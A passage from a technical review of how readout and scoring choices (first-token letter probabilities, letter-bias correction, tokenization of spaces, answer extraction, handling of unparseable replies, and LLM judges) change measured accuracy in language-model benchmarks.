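| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Without the prefix, Llama-3.1-8B's top token was something other than an option letter in nine cases out of ten, but comparing the letters' probabilities still gave 63% accuracy. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the top token was a letter only 2.4% of the time, yet the same comparison gave 97.1% accuracy. The letters' relative probabilities can therefore indicate the correct answer even when all of them are small.

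Gemma-2-9B's MMLU accuracy was 33.9% without a prefilled prefix and 72.1% with one. Without the prefix, an instruction to answer only with one of the options raised accuracy to 70.2%, so most of the gain did not require prefilling. But the same instruction lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%.

The paper describes the gains as consistent across all models and datasets, but its table includes some losses. The largest was on a test of moral decisions, where Gemma-7B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. The prefix had also worked best in preliminary trials, so another wording might do less well.

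Prefilling can also understate the accuracy of models that reason before they answer, because the prefix makes them answer immediately.

### A preference for certain letters

Even when the first token is the answer, a model may favour one letter regardless of what the options contain. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, attribute this mainly to the letters themselves, because a model can give a token such as "A" a higher probability before the content of the options has any effect.

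To measure the preference, they compute a recall for each letter. The recall r_A is the share of questions with correct answer "A" that the model gets right. With four letters and a mean recall r̄, the measure is the standard deviation

σ = √( [ (r_A − r̄)² + (r_B − r̄)² + (r_C − r̄)² + (r_D − r̄)² ] / 4 ).

If the recalls are 80%, 50%, 40% and 30%, the mean is 50% and σ is 18.7 points. A model with the same recall for every letter has a σ of zero. The measure assumes that the test's author placed the correct answers at random, since otherwise the questions with answer "A" might be easier.

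Their correction, PriDe, treats the observed probability of a letter as a product of two factors:

P_observed(letter) ∝ P_prior(letter) × P(content of the option with that letter).

It estimates the first factor and divides by it:

1. Take a small sample of test questions and run each one several times, rotating the options so that each option appears once with each letter.
2. For each letter, average the log-probabilities over these runs and turn the averages back into probabilities. The contents cancel out because every letter has had all of them.
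3. Average the results over the sample to get the prior.
4. Run each remaining question once and divide the probability of each letter by its prior.

Suppose a question has two options, "oxide" (correct) and "sulfide". With "sulfide" as A and "oxide" as B, the model gives A 0.60 and B 0.40. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.857 and B 0.143. The odds of A against B are 1.5 and 6, and their geometric mean is 3, so the prior is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Dividing by the prior in the first order gives corrected scores of 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for "sulfide" and 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for "oxide", which changes the prediction from "sulfide" to "oxide". The corrected scores in the swapped order also favour "oxide" by two to one.

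PriDe can be used without knowing the correct answers. Its rotation of the options balances the sample, so unlike Batch Calibration, it does not need to assume that the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. It assumes that the model's preference among the letters is about the same for every question.

PriDe changes only the relative probabilities of the letters, so it cannot recover an answer that those probabilities do not reflect. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared it with reading the models' written replies on MMLU. For Gemma-7B, the first-token readout scored 30.2% and the written replies scored 50.8%, and the two disagreed on 56.8% of the questions. PriDe left a large accuracy gap between them. The replies also had less letter preference than the corrected first-token readout on Gemma-7B and Llama 2 7B, the two models with more than 50% disagreement.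 On Mistral 7B, where disagreement was 10.2%, PriDe reduced the preference further and slightly raised accuracy.

They also shuffled the options repeatedly and computed the entropy of the chosen answers, which is zero if the model always picks the same answer regardless of its letter. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 bits with the first-token readout and 0.68 bits when measured from the replies. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.52 bits with both methods. Some of the instability that earlier work attributed to models therefore came from the readout, though the replies still changed with the order of the options.

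### The space before the letter

Most multiple-choice prompts end in "Answer:", and a space normally separates the colon from the letter. The experimenter can put this space in the prompt and score the token "D", or end the prompt at the colon and score the token " D", which includes the space. The text looks the same either way, but in Llama 3.1 "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423.

*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) found that practice was divided, even within widely used testing software, between scoring the letter alone and scoring it together with the space before it. Scoring the letter alone has the advantage of using the same token as the list of options. The letter with its space is the token that the model's tokenizer produces for "Answer: D", so it matches ordinary text better.

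They tested both variants on 15 models. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on MMLU for some of them.

| Model | Letter alone | Letter with space |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 71.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.8% | 74.6% |

All 15 models scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, with a median of 0.7, and Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the top model. The largest gain on any benchmark was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B, though most were far smaller. The paper's text places that gain on HellaSwag, but its table shows a rise of that size on TruthfulQA, from 63.3% to 75.0%.

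On Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of token mattered more than the order of the options. Accuracy varied by about one point across six orders, while changing the token added 1.5 to 2.5 points in each. Adding a space before every letter in the list made little difference, which suggests that matching the token in the list matters little. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the gain shrank to half a point and was no longer statistically significant. With numbers instead of letters, there was no difference, because the tokenizer always makes the space before a number a separate token.

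Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend scoring the option letter together with the space before it. Their prompts all end in "Answer:", which for instruction-tuned models is the prefilled start of the reply. The recommendation does not apply to every prompt, because after a line break the natural continuation is the letter without a space.

### Scoring the answer to another question

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, studied prompts that contain two questions, where the model may answer one while the readout scores the other. Their task uses reading-comprehension questions from RACE, a set of English exams, and has three steps:

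1. A model condenses a passage into a note of at most 32 words.
2. The same model, now seeing only the note, answers a multiple-choice question about the passage.
3. The model sees the note and the full question and forecasts how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly. It has to reply with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90.

The quoted question ends with its own instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. The request for a forecast comes after it. The readout computes a weighted average of the five permitted numbers o, where c is the prompt:

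forecast = Σ (o/100) × P(o | c) / Σ P(o | c).

Because of the division, the result always looks like an ordinary forecast, however small the probabilities are. In one example, Qwen3-4B wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. The readout used the probabilities at the first position, where "A" had almost 1 and the five numbers together had about 5 × 10⁻¹².

To detect such cases, Guo and colleagues add up the probabilities of the options' first tokens, counting each distinct token once. This sum resembles the probability mass on answer choices but covers only each option's first token. The table gives the median sum over 64 questions for seven models, before and after prefilling the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

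| Model | Mass on the five numbers | Answer letter is top token | Mass with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 98% | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 95% | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 97% | 1.000 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 98% | 0.933 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 47% | 0.991 |
| Falcon-7B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.532 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 72% | 0.888 |

The low masses have three causes. One is that the Qwen3 models answer the quoted question first. A letter was the top token in 58 of 60 cases even when the note was about an unrelated passage and gave no answer to copy. Deleting the quoted instruction to answer with a letter removed the letters from the top position for all 64 questions on each of the three models. Qwen3-32B also had a median mass of only 0.004, so a larger model did not solve the problem.

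Mistral and Falcon have a second problem. Their prompt format ends without a space or line break, so the next token is often the missing space. For Mistral, adding a space to the prompt cut the number of questions where a letter was the most likely next token from 30 to 1. For Falcon, it made the first token of a permitted number the most likely next token for 63 of the 64 questions.

In Phi-3, all five numbers begin with the same token, so the first token cannot distinguish them. Options can share a first token even when the mass is high. On G-Eval, a prompt for rating summaries, adding a space before each option raised the mass for Qwen3-4B from 0.00001 to 0.99, but the space became the first token of all five options, so every summary got the same first-token score.

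Guo and colleagues next evaluated the forecasts using the AUC, the probability that a reader who answered correctly had received a higher forecast than one who answered wrongly. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. On 240 passages, the average AUC for the three Qwen3 models was 0.493 at the original position and 0.615 after the prefix. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose from 0.523 to 0.604. The 95% interval for the improvement in the Qwen3 average is 0.045 to 0.199, but the interval for Qwen3-14B alone includes zero.

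The repaired forecasts were still poor as probabilities. Their average squared error fell from 0.475 to 0.254 for the Qwen3 models, but always forecasting 50% would have given a slightly lower error of 0.250.

Prefilling worked better than reading the number that the model eventually wrote. Averaged over the four models, the AUC was 0.613 with the prefix and 0.536 for the written number. The written numbers hardly varied; for example, Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. Written replies are therefore not always the better readout, since the probabilities can contain distinctions that are lost when the model writes a single number.

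The lm-polygraph library, which other researchers use, has a similar fault. It measures a model's confidence by showing the model a question and the answer it gave, asking whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and reading the probability of the token "True". On 500 MMLU questions, the three Qwen3 models' top token was a letter from A to D 387, 496 and 500 times. It was C or D 179, 215 and 129 times, where the model could not have been choosing between true and false. The next table shows how well three readouts separated correct answers from wrong ones, as AUC averaged over the three models.

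| Readout | MMLU | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" relative to "False", same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "A" relative to "B", after a prefix | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The probability of "True" is the combined probability of "True" and "False" multiplied by the share that goes to "True". Only that share reflects the model's judgement. The combined probability depends on how much probability the model gives to other tokens, and on Qwen3-4B it tended to be lower when the answer was correct. This lowered that model's AUC on TriviaQA to 0.185, so the library usually gave wrong answers higher confidence than correct ones.

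Dividing by the total probability of "True" and "False" fixed this readout, even though the median total was less than one in ten million. The same kind of division did not fix the reader forecasts. A low total is therefore a sign that the readout may be scoring the wrong thing, but only comparing the score with the intended target shows whether it is useful.

The confusion can also occur when a second language model marks the answers. OpenCompass, a collection of tests, has 131 such marking prompts. In 27 of them, the prompt includes a question with lettered options, and the marker's first "A" or "B" counts as "correct" or "incorrect". With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the marker, 500 verdicts included 44 errors when the right answer had the same letter as the wrong verdict. There was one error when the right answer was C or D.

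Guo and colleagues recommend looking at the top token and the model's unrestricted reply, checking that the options have different first tokens after the actual prompt, and testing for a missing space. They also recommend trying a prefix and then repeating the checks. These steps all require access to the model's probabilities. Rewording the prompt can also help. GPT-6 Astra, which was not told about the problem, wrote two new templates from a description of the task. With either template, none of eight models still had a letter as its top token for most questions.

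### Different readouts for different kinds of grammar

Grammar tests allow a direct comparison between scoring a letter and scoring the text, because each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The model must pick the acceptable sentence, so chance accuracy is 50%. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) compared nine zero-shot readouts on 67,000 English and 16,000 Chinese pairs.

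Three of the readouts score the bare sentence by its raw log-probability, by its average per token, or with a milder correction for length. Three more apply the same scores after placing the sentence in a template such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." A seventh puts both sentences into one template. The eighth lists the sentences as A and B and has the model choose a letter. The ninth asks about one sentence at a time and computes

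P("Yes") / [ P("Yes") + P("No") ],

then picks the sentence with the higher value. A general preference for "Yes" affects both sentences, so it largely cancels out. A preference for "A" does not cancel when the model chooses between letters.

The table gives accuracy on the English pairs for four of the nine readouts. Each figure is an average over five templates, except the one for the raw score of the bare sentence.

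| Model | Bare sentence, raw | In a template, raw | A or B | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 79.6% | 84.4% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 77.1% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% | 84.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.3% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2-57B | 80.4% | 83.9% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2-57B-Instruct | 79.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% | 86.8% |

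The yes-or-no readout was the best for five of the six models and did not beat choosing a letter for the sixth. On the Chinese pairs, it beat choosing a letter for every model, but scoring the sentence in a template was the best readout for all six. Choosing a letter was never the best readout in either language, even though the models had 34 to 70 billion parameters. Ide and colleagues attribute this partly to a bias toward one of the letters.

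Instruction tuning appears harmful or helpful depending on the readout. Llama-3-70B-Instruct did 2.5 points worse than the base model with bare-sentence scoring, but 15.3 points better with yes-or-no questions.

The best readout also depended on the kind of grammar tested. For most models, yes-or-no questions worked better on subject-verb agreement and on binding, which governs what a word like "herself" can refer to. Scoring the sentence in a template worked better on ellipsis, where a sentence omits words that the reader can fill in, and on quantifiers such as "all" and "every". The yes-or-no readout was less sensitive to differences in sentence length, but this did not explain the pattern, whose cause remains unknown.

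Combining the two readouts worked better than using either alone on most models. For Qwen2-57B, a majority vote over three yes-or-no predictions and two template predictions scored 90.2%, compared with 88.6% for a majority vote among human judges. The two readouts therefore made partly different mistakes, and a low score on ellipsis from yes-or-no questions alone could be due to the readout as much as to the model's grasp of grammar.

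## Extracting a label from generated text

When a model writes out its answer, a program has to map the text to a label. "Positive", "POSITIVE." and "I'd call it positive overall" are different strings that should all get the same label. The rules for this mapping, called post-processing, can change a model's score by more than 20 points and may cause some of the instability that researchers have blamed on prompts.

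### From a reply to a label

Most programs try strict rules first and use looser ones only if those fail. For film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative", the steps might be:

1. Clean the reply. Remove surrounding spaces, formatting marks and final punctuation, and change capitals to lower case, so that "POSITIVE." becomes "positive".
2. Compare the result with the labels. If it equals one of them exactly, stop.
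3. Search for a pattern, such as "the answer is" followed by a label. Programmers write these patterns as regular expressions, short formulas that describe a set of strings.
4. Look up synonyms in a table that turns "favourable" or "thumbs up" into "positive".
5. If nothing has worked, ask the model again, guess a label or record a failure.

Looser rules extract a label from more replies, but some of those labels don't match the model's answer. A program that looks for a label anywhere in the reply reads "not positive at all" as positive. Taking the last label in the reply suits a model that reasons before it answers, but it reads "Negative, though some viewers may feel more positive" as positive.

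*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) uses such a sequence for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The program looks for a number after four hash signs, then in a LaTeX box (a command that draws a frame around the answer), then after "the answer is". Otherwise, it takes the last number in the reply. The program extracted an answer from more than 99.9% of replies. But the last rule returns a number for almost any reply that contains one, so this high rate is weak evidence that the program extracted the right number. For example, the last rule would extract 3 instead of 12 from "She has 12 apples left after 3 days".

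Number formats can cause extraction errors in one language but not in another. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of multilingual maths tests, examined a published parser that treats every full stop as a decimal point and deletes the zeros after it. In German, "1.000" means one thousand, but this parser would turn it into 1. A model could then appear worse at maths in German than in English because of the parser alone.

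### Asking again and restricting the output

Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on four text classification tasks. Their prompts listed the labels and told the model to output one of them and nothing else. The models sometimes added other text, so the program repeated the prompt until the model returned a valid label.

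If each attempt is an independent sample, repeating the prompt until the model outputs a label has the same effect as dividing each label's probability by the total for all the labels. If "positive" has a probability of 0.06 and "negative" 0.02, the final label is "positive" 75% of the time, after an average of 12.5 attempts. The score doesn't reflect how rarely the model gave a usable answer.

Bucher and Martini used a temperature of 0.1, which makes retries less likely to help. This setting raises every probability to the tenth power before the program rescales them. An invalid reply that was twice as probable as a valid one becomes 1,024 times as probable, so a valid reply would take about a thousand attempts. At a temperature of zero, the model would repeat the same invalid reply on every retry. A retry rule therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts and a second rule for cases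 where every attempt is invalid.

A valid label can still be miscoded after it is extracted. One of the four tasks was to say whether a German political text expresses anger, and about 71% of the texts do not. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus scored 15% and GPT-4 scored 20%, which Bucher and Martini attribute to the difficulty of the task. But guessing without reading the texts would score between 29% and 71%, depending on how often the guess was "angry". A model that scores 15% must be able to tell the classes apart, yet get the wrong label nearly every time. Reversing every answer would give 85%, 85% and 80%, not far below the 87% to 89% of the models trained on the task. Swapping the codes 0 and 1 when converting the labels would explain this, but only the models' replies could confirm it.

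The experimenter can also prevent invalid replies instead of asking again. In constrained decoding, the software sets the probability of every token that cannot continue a valid label to zero, rescales the rest, and selects the next token from what remains. Every reply is then valid, but it may not be the model's most probable label. Suppose the labels "very positive", "very negative" and "neutral" have total probabilities of 0.033, 0.027 and 0.040. "Neutral" is the most probable label, but the two labels that start with "very" have a combined probability of 0.060, so greedy decoding picks "very" first and ends with "very positive". Scoring each complete label avoids this error.

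A constraint also turns refusals into labels, as the first-token readout does. If the prompt asks for a structured format but nothing enforces it, the program may be unable to read the output. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) tested small models on extracting facts from clinical notes. In some failures, the program found a structured object with invalid syntax. In others it found no object, mostly because the model had repeated itself endlessly. This second kind made up 2.4% of failures for models with 14 billion parameters and around 20% for smaller models. Enforcing the syntax would prevent the first kind but not always the second, since a model can repeat itself inside a valid text field.

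### Replies that fit no label

Suppose a model classifies 100 reviews into two equally common classes. The program reads 70 replies as correct and 10 as wrong, and it cannot assign the other 20 to either label. The accuracy depends on what happens to those 20:

| Treatment of the 20 replies | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Assign a label at random | (70 + 20 × ½) / 100 | 80% expected |
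| Drop them | 70 / (70 + 10) | 87.5% |

Let c, w and u be the numbers of correct, wrong and unparseable replies, n the total number of replies and k the number of classes. Accuracy is c/n if unparseable replies count as wrong, (c + u/k)/n on average if they get random labels, and c/(c + w) if they are excluded. In this example, the score with random labels varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Giving all 20 unparseable replies the same default label would also score 80% if half of those reviews belong to that class.

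The rule for handling failures can change which of two models ranks first. A second model with 78 correct replies, 22 wrong ones and no failures scores 78% under all three rules. It ranks above the first model if failures count as wrong, and below it if the program guesses a label for them or drops them.

Researchers use all three treatments. *ABCD* (2026) tries a series of patterns on replies to exam questions, then searches the last sentence, and picks a random answer if it finds none. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes unparseable replies when calculating accuracy. These replies gave several contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of tokens, or repeated themselves endlessly. The paper attributes these failures to the models rather than the parser, and gives this as a reason for dropping the replies. It seems a better reason for counting them as wrong,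 because a user who received such a reply would not have an answer. The choice made little difference in that study, since only 1.3% of a checked sample failed. Dropping that many replies instead of counting them as wrong raises a score of 80% by about one point.

Each rule can give a misleading score when extraction failures are common. If the program drops failures, a model that answers one question correctly and refuses the other 99 scores 100%. If it guesses a label, a model that refuses everything scores at chance level. If it counts failures as wrong, a model that answers every question correctly but in an unexpected format can score zero. Reporting the number of failures next to the accuracy lets a reader work out all three scores.

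### Measured extraction errors

Simple patterns can extract labels accurately. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires with fixed answer options and used a regular expression to find the chosen option. In a manual check of 100 replies per model, the extraction was correct for at least 98% of replies from every model. A refusal had to be recorded as a missing value to count as correct. The parser in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* succeeded on 98.7% of 500 replies checked by hand, with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

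A second language model can do the extraction instead. *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal logic, used one to put replies into a standard form and estimated that it was right 98% to 99% of the time. GPT-4o checked 100 cases and flagged five. A person reviewed those five and found one clear error and one doubtful case. The person checked only ten of the 95 unflagged cases, so errors that GPT-4o missed could have gone unnoticed.

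Such extractors tend to be weakest on replies that contain no answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared three readouts of multiple-choice questions with human annotations: a set of 18 regular expressions, the first-token readout, and *xFinder* (2024), a model trained to extract answers. xFinder looks for the one sentence in a reply that contains the final answer and takes the answer from it. If no such sentence exists, the correct output is no answer. Of 1,000 replies, 58 had no valid answer, but xFinder assigned labels to some of them. This resembles assigning labels at random, except that the probability of a correct label is unknown.

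Molfese and colleagues also describe a trade-off in how the prompt asks for an answer. Requiring a strict format makes the answer easier to extract, but letting the model write freely gives it room to reason, which can improve the answer. A score measured with a strict format may therefore understate what the model can do, even if the program reads every reply correctly.

The largest measurement comes from Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They tested 36 instruction-tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks without solved examples, and told the models to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. A program extracted the answer and compared it with the correct one. It required an exact match for multiple-choice questions and used ROUGE-L, a measure of the word sequences two texts share, for questions about a passage. For maths, it used software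 that recognises equivalent expressions.

A large language model marked all the replies to find out how many were correct. Its marks agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human judgments. The table shows how far the program's scores differed from these marks. A parsing failure means the program found no answer, and a matching error means it found one but compared it wrongly with the correct answer.

| Model | Task | Change in accuracy | From parsing | From matching | Change in rank |
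|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Maths | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | Multiple choice | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | up 1.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Passage questions | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Passage questions | −20.2 | 0.0 | −20.2 | up 7.0 |

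The changes in rank are averages over the tasks in each group. On passage questions, most of the models in the published breakdown lost 20 points or more, so a model that lost 20 could still move up. The ranking changed so much on multiple-choice questions because some models lost almost nothing and others lost more than 20 points. A model's loss also varies by type of task, so adding back a fixed number of points would not correct its score. Llama-3 70B, for example, lost 30 points on maths and one on multiple choice.

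Most of these errors don't show up in a count of parsing failures. Qwen-3 32B followed the format on nearly all multiple-choice questions and still lost 23 points in the comparison. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many matching errors to overly wordy answers. For instance, an exact match would reject "D. Oxide" if the stored answer were "D".

The Llama-3 70B result on maths also shows why dropping failures is risky. Parsing failed on more than 60% of the model's replies, but marking those replies wrong lowered its accuracy by 29 points, so fewer than half of them were correct. Dropping them would assume that the model did as well on those questions as on the rest. Replacing them with random guesses makes little sense when the answer can be any number.

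One remedy that adds little computation is to use a second model only when parsing fails. On multiple-choice questions, the program's verdicts matched the reference marks for 88.8% of replies. Agreement rose to 90.5% when BERT-as-a-Judge, a small network trained to compare answers, marked only the replies that the program couldn't parse, and to 97.7% when it marked every reply. These last two figures may be a little too high, because the network was trained on marks from the same large model that supplied the reference marks. The difference between them is still large, because the fallback can't correct cases where the program extracted an answer but compared it wrongly.

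Re-marking only the replies that a strict program rejected can raise measured accuracy but never lower it, because it does not catch wrong answers that the program accepted. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 406 items about Indian financial regulations. Strict scoring counted 86 errors. After a second model reviewed them, 24 remained, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 94.1%.

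### Whether a judge removes the effect of the template

An LLM judge receives the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt templates disappears when an LLM judge scores the replies. On this view, studies of how accuracy varies between templates mostly measured the failures of rigid scoring rules.

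The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Four models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Gemini 2.0 Flash also served as the judge. On the multiple-choice tests, the older method compared the log-probabilities of the options, which was possible only for the open models.

When scored by log-probability, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, the chance level, to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90.27% with a standard deviation of 0.46 points. The paper's text also gives a range of 17 points for the judge, which cannot be right. Twelve values with a range of 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 17/√24, or about 3.5 points, which occurs when two values lie at the ends and ten in the middle. A range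 of 1.7 points would fit, so the decimal point may be misplaced.

They also measured whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. For K models, the rank correlation between two templates is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With four models, identical orders give 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8 and reversing the order gives −1. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates.

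| Test | Models | Older method | Without judge | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | Option probabilities | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | Option probabilities | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 | Option probabilities | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | Parsed answer | 0.96 | 0.96 |

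The average would be 0.92 if 60% of the template pairs ranked the models in the same order and the rest differed by one swap of adjacent models. On GPQA, the order still changed a good deal between templates, even with the judge. The paper's main table gives higher figures for the judge on the first three tests, between 0.90 and 0.95, but these include the commercial models. On ARC-Challenge, all three commercial models scored well above the open ones, so including them increases the agreement between rankings without making any model's scores more stable.

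On the multiple-choice tests, the comparison changes both the output used and the way a label is extracted from it. The older method applies a fixed rule to option probabilities, while the judge interprets the written reply. Five of the 12 templates instruct the model to put other words before its choice, such as "I have chosen option", which can cause a first-token mismatch. Using the written reply would fix that even without a judge. Separating the two effects would require a third condition in which a good parser is applied to the same replies, and Hua and colleagues do not report one for these tests.

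On the other two tests, both methods score written replies, so they differ only in the scoring rule. For MATH, the rule-based program simplifies the extracted expression and checks whether it is equivalent to the correct one. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's, so a judge is not necessary for stability. But the MATH prompts contained solved examples, which show the model the expected format, and the templates differed only in short headings such as "Problem" or "Solution". Several were identical apart from the examples. Replies to the more varied multiple-choice templates would probably be harder to parse.

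On NarrativeQA, the older rule scored a reply by how many words it shared with the correct answer, so "fifty years" gets half credit when the correct answer is "50 years". Replacing this rule with a judge raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.87, so a judge helps when the rule is crude. The paper's text gives the lower figure as 0.40, but its table gives 0.59.

Hua and colleagues had three students mark replies by hand. For each benchmark, they took 50 questions and one model's replies under all 12 templates. They compared the students' majority verdict with the judge's by Cohen's kappa,

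κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two markers agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Over all six benchmarks, kappa was 0.92. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but there the students agreed no better with each other.

The same marks show that the template still affects individual answers. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates, compared with 68% on MATH and only 52% on GPQA. So for almost half of the GPQA questions, at least one template changed whether Gemma 2 was right, even when people did the marking. Overall accuracy can stay steady because the questions a template gains offset those it loses. Hua and colleagues' view that the template has a minimal effect on correctness therefore describes the averages better than the individual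 answers, which matter to someone who uses a model to label documents one by one.

The finding also holds for an older model, Llama 2 7B, released in 2023. Switching to the judge raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 2. So much of the spread in accuracy on lettered multiple-choice questions seems to come from the readout. No one has run the same check on Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests of classification prompts, where the position of the instruction changed accuracy by up to 47 points.

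### How judges depend on their own prompts

A judge is also a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may change with the prompt's wording. Hua and colleagues did not vary the wording of the judge's prompt, but they tried a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge. The results for six of the seven models hardly changed. The accuracy of the seventh, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

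Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did so for 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge received an item with one instruction, with the same instruction again, and with a reworded one. For example, one prompt asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another whether it is "accurate". The repeat matters because some judges disagree with themselves even when nothing has changed. The measure is

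ΔJSS = (agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between two identical prompts).

Claude Haiku gave the same verdict on 100% of factual statements after a plain repeat and on 95.6% after rewording, a drop of 4.4 points. The next table gives the average drop for each task. It excludes results where a judge gave the same verdict on less than 90% of plain repeats, because rewording may barely lower agreement that is already low, making a noisy judge look stable.

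| Task | Judges | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 24 | −0.057 |
| Choose the response that people preferred | 20 | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 24 | −0.034 |

The five-point scale accounts for much of the first result. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss shrank to 0.074. They chose 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice, but only after seeing the first judge's results. Judges from the same company are not independent evidence. When the analysis adjusted for this, only the losses on coherence and factual truth were clearly above 0.02.

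The benchmark's makers withdrew an earlier version containing a template that reversed the meaning of the answers. The new version has automatic checks for such errors, but no independent judge has confirmed that the paired instructions mean exactly the same thing. Part of the measured loss could therefore come from models responding reasonably to a slightly different question.

These results do not directly contradict Hua and colleagues. The judges in *JudgeSense* had no correct answer to compare with, which makes their task harder than matching a reply to a reference. Verdicts can also change without changing the score, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

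The result of matching a reply to a reference still depends on which judge is used. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five judges with manual marks. Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. The study used its judge to break ties, so the cases may have been harder than average. A judge also needs rules for unclear answers, as a parser does. Under the study's prompt, the judge must reject a reply if reaching the answer takes "strong inference", and must count only the explicit final answer if the reply states one.

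Small judge models can be less accurate than the rules they replace. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests on MMLU, the pattern-matching program agreed with the reference marks 88.1% of the time. The rate was 50.2% for Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion parameters, 66.6% for JudgeLM (a 33-billion-parameter model built for judging), and 98.6% for Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters.

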